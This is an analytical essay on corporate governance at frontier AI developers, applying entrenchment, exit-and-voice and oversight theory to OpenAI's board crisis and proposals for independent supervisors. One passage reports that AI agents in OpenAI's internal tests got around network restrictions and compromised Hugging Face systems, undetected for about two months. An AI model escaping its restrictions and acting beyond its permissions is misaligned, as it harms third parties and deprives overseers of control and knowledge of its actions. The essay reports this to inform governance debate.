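By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI had promised to do likewise. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, welcome this but point out that an evaluator who works inside the company and has a right to publish still cannot stop anything. They want each developer to state publicly who inside the company can halt the training or release of a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens if AI systems are built faster than anyone can check them.

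Their first measure would require the company to record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning. A supervisor would see the whole record, while the public would see a summary that kept the challengers' names private. A company's account of these arrangements would count as an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number that outsiders could check, and a power to stop that someone had used or tested. A company that had never tested its power to stop would have to admit it.

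The second measure is a supervisor with authority to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. All participating developers would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, so no company could cut off the supervisor's salary after being refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with banking, where supervisors begin with a question or a warning and seldom need their strongest powers. The equivalent for a mission board would be a set of penalties much less drastic than dismissal. A board committee at OpenAI can already delay releases, but it is part of the company.

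They also propose publishing how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would commit in advance to the checks it must finish before taking the next step. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would make it harder to use a short product life as a reason for approving something without examining it.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 suggests that informing the board would solve only part of the problem. AI agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, the executives could not have told the board what was happening because they did not know themselves.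 The last row of the table, where nobody is informed in more than half of cases, is closer to this situation. In the model, nothing happens when nobody is informed, but a real company may carry on training.

Nobody has yet shown that these proposals work. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that theory explains the form of their measures but doesn't establish that the measures would succeed. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The supervisor they propose would depend on the company for access and expertise, as part-time directors already do. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 even though the Swiss regulator had expressed concerns for years and had used many of its powers.

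### Why ordinary boards can still dismiss a chief executive

Directors of ordinary companies are also part-time and badly informed, yet they do dismiss chief executives. This is a good objection to the simplest form of the argument, because ignorance alone cannot explain why a mission board would be worse at removing one. OpenAI's board was also able to dismiss its chief executive but had difficulty making the dismissal last.

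Directors of ordinary companies do not have to rely only on what the chief executive tells them. Falling profits and share prices show that something is wrong, even to directors who have not read the board papers. Large shareholders may demand a change, and they will probably support the directors who make it. The board then has to justify its decision in light of a public record of failure.

OpenAI's directors had to defend dismissing Altman when revenue, users and the value of employees' shares had all grown under him, and almost nobody outside the boardroom could observe the failing they alleged. The problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe affects dismissals as well as pay, because a board that removes an executive for neglecting an unmeasured task can offer only its own word against the executive's measured results. A share price would not have helped the directors, since it mostly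 reflects expected profit. Directors of a founder-controlled company would face much the same difficulty if they dismissed the founder over safety while the company was profitable.

In *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, Trautman and Foster (2025) point to the value of professional, experienced directors. More experienced directors might have avoided the haste that WilmerHale criticised, but they would still have had no simple public measure of what had gone wrong.

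Weak supervision explains well why the dismissal at OpenAI came late and rested on thin evidence, but it explains the reversal less well. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed superior always gets her way because none of her decisions hurts the subordinate enough to make him quit. They acknowledge that his right to quit becomes important once her decision can impose a substantial loss on him. OpenAI's directors had made up their minds before they acted, but they still gave way when staff threatened to quit.

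## The view that executives make themselves costly to remove

Directors may be sure they want to dismiss a chief executive but find that the company has become hard to run without him. He has some influence over this because he decides much of what the company invests in and whom it deals with. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) explains how a manager can use those decisions to protect his job.

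### Investments that suit one manager

The manager of the hardware shop could keep the stock records in a system that only he understands. The owner would pay for the system, and any new manager would need months to work it out. Shleifer and Vishny give a similar example of a secretary's files. They call this a manager-specific investment, meaning it is worth more to the firm under the present manager than under a successor.

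Their main example is a railway with spare cash. The chief executive is the best available person to run a railway, but the shareholders would gain most if he paid the cash out as dividends. He upgrades the railway instead. The company can't get the money back, so when the directors later consider replacing him, they compare only what the railway would earn under him with what it would earn under someone else. The upgrade has widened that difference in his favour, so he can ask for higher pay, more perquisites or more freedom to set strategy.

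This can happen even if the directors are paying attention, because they may see that an investment has made the company more dependent on the chief executive but be unable to tell whether it was a good one. Shleifer and Vishny point out that it is hard to tell, even several years later, whether a manager overpaid by 10 per cent for another company.

In their model, a firm that invests I is worth aB(I) − pI before it pays its manager, where a is the manager's ability, p is the cost of each unit of investment, and B(I) rises with I at a decreasing rate. For illustration, suppose B(I) is 20√I, p is 1, the present manager's ability is 1 and a successor's is 0.8, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Suppose also that the manager can bargain for a quarter of the gap between the firm's value under him and its value under a successor.

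| Who chooses the investment | Investment | Value under him | Value under a successor | Gap | His pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants the highest value | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| A manager who owns 20% of the shares | 144 | 96 | 48 | 48 | 12 |
| A manager who owns about 9% | 225 | 75 | 15 | 60 | 15 |

The manager who owns 20 per cent of the shares reduces the firm's value by $4 million. Counting both his pay and his shares, he gains $0.8 million, while the other shareholders lose $4.8 million. As Shleifer and Vishny note, a manager can do a lot of damage in pursuit of a fairly small reward.

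In this version of the model, only the manager's own shareholding restrains him. By his own account, Altman held no shares in OpenAI, so he did not have that restraint. A fixed salary looks attractive if the worry is that a chief executive will neglect safety for revenue, but worse if it is that he will make the company depend on him. In practice the board can also stop a manager, and at an ordinary company so can a hostile buyer.

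### Promises that employees trust only him to keep

Shleifer and Vishny think a manager can entrench himself through his employees' loyalty, but not just by hiring them, because a successor can dismiss them. He can make valuable employees unwritten promises of future promotions and high pay. They may also believe that he judges their work better than anyone else would, or that he is unusually committed to their part of the business. If he goes, they will expect less from the company and some will quit.

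A manager has a reason to prefer unwritten contracts that rest on his own reputation, because they may lose their value when he leaves, whereas a written contract would bind the company whoever ran it. Shleifer and Vishny write that he "will make sure that his departure is disruptive". They mention Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left. They add that Ross was among the highest-paid chief executives in the United States.

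The same reasoning explains how a company's share price can jump when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though dismissing him would have been a mistake. After a death, the company probably keeps many of his relationships and stops paying for them. A dismissed executive can take those relationships elsewhere, as Altman could have done in November 2023 by accepting Microsoft's offer.

Investors in other AI developers also face some risk of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk to the business. Prospectuses routinely warn about the loss of senior executives, so the entry is weak evidence that Anthropic depends on Amodei more than other companies depend on their executives.

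### A rule for deciding on a dismissal

The rule below is an illustration built on Shleifer and Vishny's idea and does not appear in their paper. A board should dismiss its chief executive only if

Vs − C − qL > Vi

Vi is the company's value to the board if the executive stays, and Vs is its value under a successor. C is the cost of the disruption that any dismissal causes. q is the chance that staff leave en masse, and L is the further loss if they do.

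Suppose Vs is 112, C is 4, L is 60 and Vi is 100. If nobody followed the executive out, the board would gain 8 by dismissing him. Dismissal is therefore worthwhile only if q, the chance of a mass departure, is below 8/60, or 13.3 per cent. If the directors think that chance is 20 per cent, they should keep him, even though they expect a successor to run the company 12 per cent better.

| Case | Vs | C | L | Vi | Dismissal pays if q is below |
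|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 112 | 4 | 60 | 100 | 13.3% |
| A mass departure would do more damage | 112 | 4 | 90 | 100 | 8.9% |
| The company suits a successor less well | 106 | 4 | 60 | 100 | 3.3% |
| The executive performs better | 112 | 4 | 60 | 106 | 3.3% |

People close to OpenAI's board in 2023 thought both q and L were high. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times. Nadella said he was "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. If q is 50 per cent and the other numbers are the same as in the starting case, a successor would have to be worth more than 134 to justify the dismissal. But a board can only estimate q, and much of its information comes from people who want the executive back.

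The rule also applies to Toner's remark about destroying the company. A mission board should measure value by the mission, so a director who thinks the company's collapse might serve the mission could put L at zero or below. The threat of a mass departure would then give her no reason to back down. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, in effect put L much higher.

The rule covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out the effect on later chief executives. If a board always keeps an executive whose departure would be disruptive enough, his successors will learn that they can keep their jobs by making their own departures disruptive. A board that expects to supervise the company for decades might therefore remove such an executive, accepting some loss now to discourage his successors from doing this.

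### Why successful chief executives get friendlier boards

A chief executive can also protect himself by influencing who sits on the board. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modelled this in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, nobody knows at first how able the chief executive is, and the directors revise their estimate as they watch the company's results. Good results make him look better than any potential replacement, which gives him bargaining power.

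A successful chief executive can use some of his power to raise his pay and some to influence the choice of new directors. He prefers directors who will watch him less closely, because they are less likely to discover something that might make him lose his job. The existing directors partly give way because they want to keep him. If the results are bad, they will probably replace him or choose more independent colleagues. Boards therefore tend to become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, even if no one breaks a rule.

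The outcome is not necessarily bad for shareholders, who keep a manager with a good record. But the directors supervise him least when they think best of him, so they may be slow to notice if he changes or if they misjudged him.

Hermalin and Weisbach's later survey of research on boards, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), reports that boards do seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. It also reports that a board's composition is related to its decisions about replacing the chief executive, but not to the company's performance. One would expect this if companies with successful managers end up with weaker boards, since the good results and the weak supervision would tend to cancel out in the data.

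Altman offered a similar view of Musk in court. He testified that Musk had wanted total control of any for-profit version of OpenAI and had promised to reduce it over time. According to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Altman doubted the promise because he had seen in his work with start-ups that leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

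### OpenAI's board since 2023

OpenAI is a reasonable case for examining the pattern Hermalin and Weisbach describe, because its chief executive proved hard to replace in November 2023 and the company then rebuilt its board almost entirely.

| Date | Who joined or left |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined; Adam D'Angelo stayed |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined; Altman returned |
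| June 2024 to January 2025 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi joined |
| 2025 | Simo left to become an executive at OpenAI; Summers resigned |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince joined |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board only |

The best evidence for the theory comes from the negotiations over Altman's return to OpenAI. The technology news site GeekWire has described messages he sent to Microsoft's executives while he had no job at OpenAI. In them, he proposed that he return as chief executive but not as a director, and that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form the board that would supervise him. Those three became the new board.

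The same messages show that Altman did not get everything he wanted. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman seemed to agree but said he would accept Summers to save the company. Summers resigned from the board in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

By late 2026 the Foundation's board had 11 members. Apart from Altman, only D'Angelo had served before the dismissal, so nine of the ten people supervising Altman had joined since his return. This count is a crude guide to loyalty, because Toner joined in 2021, when Altman was already chief executive, and voted to dismiss him two years later.

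OpenAI's board has become more independent by the usual test, which is whether directors work for the company. Three of its six directors were employees in November 2023, compared with one of 11, Altman, in late 2026. The test does not measure how closely the other directors monitor him, which is what matters in Hermalin and Weisbach's model.

Commercial plans explain some of the appointments. The OpenAI Foundation put Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, on its own board and on the board of the commercial company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, treats this as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027. Vince was to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. An experienced banker in that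 post might supervise spending more strictly than a friend of the chief executive would, but it is less clear that he would notice a problem with a safety test.

Christiano's appointment fits the theory badly, because a chief executive free to pick any director would be unlikely to start with such a critic of the industry. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, until 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined the board, he wrote that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

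OpenAI had less choice than usual, though, because its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website that is very critical of the company, notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and soon after the attack on Hugging Face. It adds that Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the 11 directors without a vote on the company's board.

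The OpenAI Foundation also gave Christiano a place on its Safety and Security Committee, which Syzov describes as having the final say over the release of new models. OpenAI's critics therefore got a sceptic onto the committee that can refuse a release. But Christiano is only an observer at the company's own board meetings, so he would have no vote if its directors considered dismissing Altman. He would have one of 11 votes if the Foundation considered replacing those directors.

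The appointments moderately support Hermalin and Weisbach. Altman had a large say over the board when his bargaining power was highest. The clearest move towards independence since then came after a regulator demanded it, which suggests that bargaining between the directors and the chief executive would not have produced it.

### What the entrenchment indices count

Economists who measure entrenchment across many companies usually study charters, bylaws and executives' contracts. *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, examined about 1,500 large American companies in the 1990s and counted how many of 24 provisions restricting shareholders' rights each company had. An investor who bought the companies with the fewest provisions and bet against those with the most would have earned about 8.5 per cent a year more than standard measures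 of risk could explain. Companies with many provisions also had lower valuations and profits.

Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell asked which provisions mattered in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009). They built an entrenchment index from six of the 24:

- a staggered board, where shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
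- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger
- a similar requirement for changing the charter
- a poison pill, which makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply
- golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover

Between 1990 and 2003, companies with more of these six provisions had lower valuations and worse share returns. The other 18 provisions had no such association.

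Neither study proves that the provisions caused the damage. A company whose shares are already cheap has more reason to fear a takeover, so it may adopt defences. Kenneth Lehn, Sukesh Patro and Mengxin Zhao tested this in 2007 using valuations from the early 1980s, before most companies had adopted the provisions. Companies with low valuations in the early 1980s tended to have high scores in the 1990s, and once the researchers controlled for those earlier valuations, the scores no longer predicted valuation. Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang found in 2013 that the link between the scores and share returns had disappeared after the 1990s. They thought investors had learned to take the provisions into account when pricing shares.

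Managers can also protect themselves by owning shares. *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) compared 371 large American companies in 1980. As the directors' shareholding rose, the company's market value relative to the cost of its assets rose, then fell, then rose slightly. A plausible explanation is that a small stake gives managers a reason to care about the share price, while a larger one also makes them hard to remove.

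The indices would have measured none of what protected Altman in 2023. No charter term protected him, and four directors could dismiss him without notice. A poison pill would have been pointless because nobody could buy a nonprofit. His protection came from staff who would follow him and a major partner that would employ him, and neither fact appears in a charter.

They would also miss most other frontier developers, because both teams left out companies with unequal classes of shares, which would exclude Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. Those companies' charters protect the people in charge through voting rights that make the six provisions largely unnecessary.

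### Whether OpenAI's computing deals depend on Altman

OpenAI aims to spend about $600 billion on computing capacity by 2030, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti leaves role and will become adviser*. Commitments of that size could entrench a chief executive if they were hard to reverse and worth less under anyone else. They are hard to reverse, since data centres take years to build and suppliers expect payment, but it is much less certain that they would lose value under a successor.

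Altman did not handle all of OpenAI's computing agreements himself. Sachin Katti, who ran computing at OpenAI for about a year, was central to a $20 billion agreement for chips from Cerebras and to agreements with SB Energy and Amazon's cloud business, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). He also worked on Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Press reports in 2025 described Altman, Brockman and a few colleagues negotiating the largest agreements with chip makers and cloud companies, with little help from outside banks.

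Katti set 15 November 2026 as his last day, and Uday Ruddarraju, who had come from xAI in July 2025, was to take over the whole computing organisation and report to Brockman. If the agreements rested on Katti's personal relationships, replacing him would be risky. OpenAI evidently thinks someone else can manage the agreements, although Katti will remain as an adviser. His departure is weak evidence of what would happen if Altman left, because Altman is still there to reassure suppliers.

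Anthropic is a better comparison because Altman does not run it, yet suppliers have signed similarly enormous contracts with it. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

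Shleifer and Vishny point out that a manager who is slightly better than his replacement becomes more valuable as the company grows, because the advantage applies to a larger business. If a successor wasted 1 per cent more of the $600 billion than Altman would, the difference would be $6 billion. Big contracts can therefore make a board more cautious about changing the chief executive, even when every contract is with the company.

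OpenAI's funding may depend on Altman more than its chip supply does. The company has to keep raising money to pay for its commitments, and some investors may be backing him personally. A lender or supplier could also include a contract clause letting it withdraw if he leaves. Shleifer and Vishny mention debt that falls due when management changes. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether its contracts contain similar terms.

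Some of the deals raise a separate problem. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally own shares in Cerebras, and that Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has discussed selling power to OpenAI. If they pushed OpenAI into bad terms for their own benefit, this would be ordinary self-dealing, an agency cost of the kind Jensen and Meckling described. It would not by itself make Altman harder to remove, and a successor without such interests might bargain harder.

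Boards can limit manager-specific investment in several ways. Shleifer and Vishny suggest a fixed budget, which slows spending enough for directors to see how a manager performs before he can commit more. An AI developer's board could approve computing contracts in stages, though the company might lose capacity to a rival while it waited. They also suggest generous severance pay, since an executive who will be well paid if he loses his job has less reason to make the company depend on him.

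### An able manager and an entrenched one look alike

In the dismissal table, the threshold falls to 3.3 per cent whether an executive makes the company worth 6 more under himself or 6 less under a successor. An outsider who sees only that the board keeps him can't tell which he has done. In either case, he would win loyal staff, good terms from suppliers and an agreeable board.

Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments building on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders, even if they also protect him. Their evidence that managers go too far comes mainly from bad acquisitions, wasteful oil exploration and resistance to takeovers, often in declining industries. Frontier AI is growing very fast, so this evidence applies poorly to it. They also admit that they could hardly disprove the simpler explanation that managers pursue projects they enjoy without thinking about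 entrenchment.

Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers (who later joined OpenAI's board) take a more favorable view of entrenchment in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988). They argue that shareholders may want to entrench a trustworthy manager because employees and suppliers will then believe promises that nobody can write into a contract. Researchers who joined a developer because its chief executive promised to take safety seriously might likewise want him to be hard to remove. The argument depends on the executive being trustworthy, however, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors said they doubted that theirs was.

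Altman's record fits either reading. OpenAI grew very quickly under him, so employees and investors had good reason to want him back whether or not he had encouraged them to depend on him. Under Shleifer and Vishny's theory, a manager may entrench himself without planning to, simply by preferring the projects and people he is good with. The theory suggests watching how a chief executive treats possible successors. Giving deputies their own relationships with suppliers, investors and the board makes him easier to replace, so an executive trying to entrench himself would avoid it.

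## The view that power lies with staff who can leave

A company owns its computers and patents, but its researchers can resign. Economists had usually attributed power inside a firm to ownership, because the owner of a machine decides who may use it. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales attribute power to control over access to a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or a person. Access means the chance to use the resource or work with it.

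Access gives an employee power only if he uses it. In a summary of Rajan and Zingales's later work, the business school Chicago Booth gives the example of a brokerage that passes the names of possible clients to a new broker. Almost anyone could replace him on his first day, but the firm comes to need him if he turns the names into loyal clients. If he neglects them, the firm can give the names to someone else. Rajan and Zingales argue that access can therefore be a better reward than ownership, which an employee would keep whether or not he made the effort.

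If the critical resource is a person, the company's shareholders do not own it. At an AI developer, managers decide who can use the largest computing clusters and see unpublished results. A researcher with that access learns how to train large models, and she keeps that knowledge if she leaves.

### Saatchi & Saatchi

Rajan and Zingales illustrate this with Saatchi & Saatchi, which the brothers Maurice and Charles Saatchi had built into the world's largest advertising agency. By 1994 it had gone through several poor years. American fund managers, who controlled about 30 per cent of the shares, objected to a generous share option package for Maurice, the chairman. The board sacked him on 16 December, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacked Saatchi Brothers May Start Own Ad Agency*.

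About a month later, three senior executives resigned, including the heads of the British and North American businesses, according to The Independent's *Saatchi in crisis as top trio quit*. They joined the brothers in a new agency, M&C Saatchi, which soon won the British Airways and Mars accounts. The old company changed its name to Cordiant, and managers in at least two of its subsidiaries were soon discussing management buyouts, according to The Independent.

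Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, explain why Maurice Saatchi's departure did so much damage. Colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been less productive without him, so his talent gave him control over theirs. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have acted years earlier by deciding for themselves who reported to whom and which executives saw which clients.

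The shareholders still removed him, though, and he never came back. Most of the agency's 11,000 employees stayed. The directors also had a case against him. One of them, Tom Russell, accused him of mismanagement on a massive scale and called some of his expenses "egregious", The Independent reported. The agency was already struggling, so nobody can say how much of its later trouble came from losing him.

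An advertising agency is also cheap to copy. Rajan and Zingales wrote when finance was becoming easier to raise, and they thought this had made buildings and equipment a less important source of power. Researchers who leave a frontier AI developer need computing power worth billions of dollars to continue the same work, so the strength of their threat to leave depends heavily on whether someone is ready to supply it.

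### When a threat to leave together is credible

The following game uses invented numbers for illustration. Each employee decides whether to leave without knowing what the others will do. If a share x of the staff leaves, staying is worth 4(1 − x), because the developer has less to offer as more researchers leave. Leaving is worth 2 to someone with a guaranteed job at a rival and 0.5 to someone without one.

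Staying is worth 4(1 − x) to an employee, where x is the share of her colleagues who leave. She will leave if she expects this to be less than the value of leaving. Leaving is worth 0.5 without a guaranteed job and 2 with one, so the guarantee lowers the share of colleagues she must expect to leave from more than 87.5 per cent to more than half. More generally, if staying is worth v when nobody leaves, and leaving is worth w, she will leave if she expects more than a share 1 − w/v of her colleagues to do so.

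| Situation | v | w | Share who must be expected to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job waiting | 4 | 0.5 | 87.5% |
| A rival guarantees jobs | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Guaranteed jobs, but staff must wait a year to start | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Guaranteed jobs, and the company has become a worse place to work | 3 | 2 | 33.3% |

Employees are all worse off if everyone leaves, even with guaranteed jobs, because each gets 2 instead of 4. But if an employee expects most of the others to go, leaving is still her best choice. The result therefore depends on what employees expect each other to do, and a public list of signatures changes those expectations quickly.

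In November 2023, about 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter to the board threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone there. Even if about 360 of the signatories had been bluffing, the rest would still have made up more than half the staff. Signing also carried little risk, because nobody would have to move if the board gave way.

If staff threatened to leave, a board that cared only about money would give in to save the company. A board indifferent to money would still have to consider that if the staff left together for Microsoft, the research would continue where the directors had no authority. Toner had said that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, but the move to Microsoft would not have destroyed the research, so the directors had to compare weak supervision of it with none.

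This argument is weaker if the staff would have scattered. Murati feared that some would go to Google DeepMind or to Musk, and a team divided among several employers would probably have lost months. A director who wanted slower AI development might have thought the delay worthwhile, although the researchers would also have strengthened OpenAI's rivals.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can exit, by leaving or buying elsewhere, or use voice, his term for any attempt to change the organisation from within, such as a private complaint or a public protest.

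Hirschman had expected competition from lorries for long-distance freight to force Nigeria's railways to improve, but they still ran badly. The government covered their losses, so losing customers did the managers little harm. Exit also weakened protest, because the customers who would have complained most effectively had already switched to lorries.

He saw the same danger in state schools. When a school declines, the parents who care most about education and would have fought hardest to improve the school are often the first to move their children to a private one.

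Suppose that in the game, a tenth of the staff are so worried about safety that staying is worth only 1.5 to them. If they can get jobs worth 2 elsewhere, they leave whatever anyone else does. Staying is then worth 3.6 to the others, so nobody follows. The company loses a tenth of its staff, including nearly all its critics. Hirschman noticed that people in power sometimes welcome the loss of their critics, as when governments encourage their opponents to emigrate.

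The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. Voice therefore works best when members could go elsewhere but do not leave at the first disappointment.

Loyalty, the attachment that delays leaving, gives voice time to work. A loyal member stays because she hopes that she or someone else can put things right. Hirschman thought loyalty most useful when a slightly better alternative is close by, because otherwise everyone would move there and nobody would try to repair the original. But a member cannot credibly threaten to leave if managers know she is completely loyal. Hirschman also suggested that people who gave up a lot to join an organisation are slow to admit that it has declined, though they may protest more fiercely once they do.

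Some organisations cause harm that people cannot escape by leaving. Hirschman was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, and who would still have lived in a country at war if they had. Such an official can come to believe that he must stay to prevent something worse, and the belief may grow stronger as the policy gets worse. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in a similar position, because resigning does not protect her from what her former colleagues build.

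In 1993 Hirschman returned to the subject in an article about the end of East Germany, where exit had weakened voice for most of the country's history. Before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, discontented people could leave for West Germany, and the government later expelled some of its critics or let them go. Poland had no such neighbour to absorb its dissidents and developed a much stronger opposition.

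In East Germany in 1989, exit and voice reinforced each other. Hungary opened its border with Austria and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, while others crowded into West German embassies. People who had privately decided to leave saw how many others had too. The exodus also shocked citizens who were loyal enough to stay, and they began to demonstrate. Some demonstrators in Leipzig had chanted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying. The government fell within weeks.

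East Germany's experience suggests that resignations help the critics who remain if they are public and convince loyal colleagues that something is badly wrong. A researcher's quiet departure for a better-paid job does not have this effect.

### What keeps researchers where they are

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, which usually vest over several years, so an employee who leaves early gives up some of them. Rajan and Zingales call delayed vesting extra "glue", because an employee's part of the gains depends on her staying. They also point out that shares help people coordinate. Each shareholder gains if the others stay committed, and a new competitor's shares are worth little while few people expect it to succeed.

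If unvested shares raise the value of staying from 4 to 5, an employee with a guaranteed job elsewhere will leave only if she expects 60 per cent of her colleagues to leave, instead of 50. This normally keeps a company together. But the shares are worth much less if the company breaks up, so a decision that threatens their value gives the whole staff a reason to object at the same time. OpenAI's directors made such a decision when they dismissed Altman shortly before a planned sale of employees' shares.

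Competition for researchers has weakened some of the incentives that keep staff from leaving. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI would drop the waiting period before new employees' shares start to vest. Dropping this period gives new staff less reason to stay, but a company that keeps it may fail to hire them.

Rajan and Zingales wanted companies to publish figures on how well they keep their key employees. AI developers rarely do, so outsiders have to estimate. SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks careers through public data, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. These figures cover all staff, so they do not show how many of the most important researchers left.

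California makes leaving easier than many other places do. Non-compete clauses bar employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave, and California's courts have refused to enforce them against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century. Microsoft could therefore offer jobs to all of OpenAI's staff without checking their contracts for non-competes. Departing employees still may not take trade secrets with them.

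British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to clauses lasting six months or a year, during which it went on paying them. Even on full pay, a researcher bound for a year may find her knowledge out of date before she can use it, because the field moves so fast. With such clauses in force, a rival could not have taken on a British developer's staff over a weekend. In the game, these clauses correspond to the case where leaving is worth 1 and the necessary share rises to 75 per cent.

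### The price of speaking out

A former employee can still criticise the company if her contract lets her. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that they had agreed to this. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

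Unlike ordinary vesting, which penalises people for leaving, these terms penalised them for speaking afterwards. OpenAI could therefore let a critic leave without the publicity that had turned exit into protest in East Germany. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

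In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, and to let staff report those concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

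SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for handling safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter. A mission board at such a company should therefore have a source of information besides the chief executive, although managers still run the channel.

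British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety, and voids any contract term that would prevent the disclosure. Neither country's law gives a whistleblower the power to stop a release, but both make speaking up less risky, which should matter most to employees who want to stay.

### Resignations over safety

OpenAI lost many of its safety-minded staff in late 2020 and early 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Hirschman's theory would predict that their departure weakened the internal pressure for caution at OpenAI. It also gave the next group of worried researchers another place to work.

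In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company within days of each other. The team had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to product development. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that OpenAI then disbanded the team and said it would redistribute the work. Leike joined Anthropic. The two departures drew much attention, but there is little sign that they gave the remaining staff more power.

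Anthropic had few such resignations before 2026. In February that year, Mrinank Sharma left its safety team, saying the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Joe Benton left the same team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He wanted to inform the public from outside the company and argued that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone else finding out.

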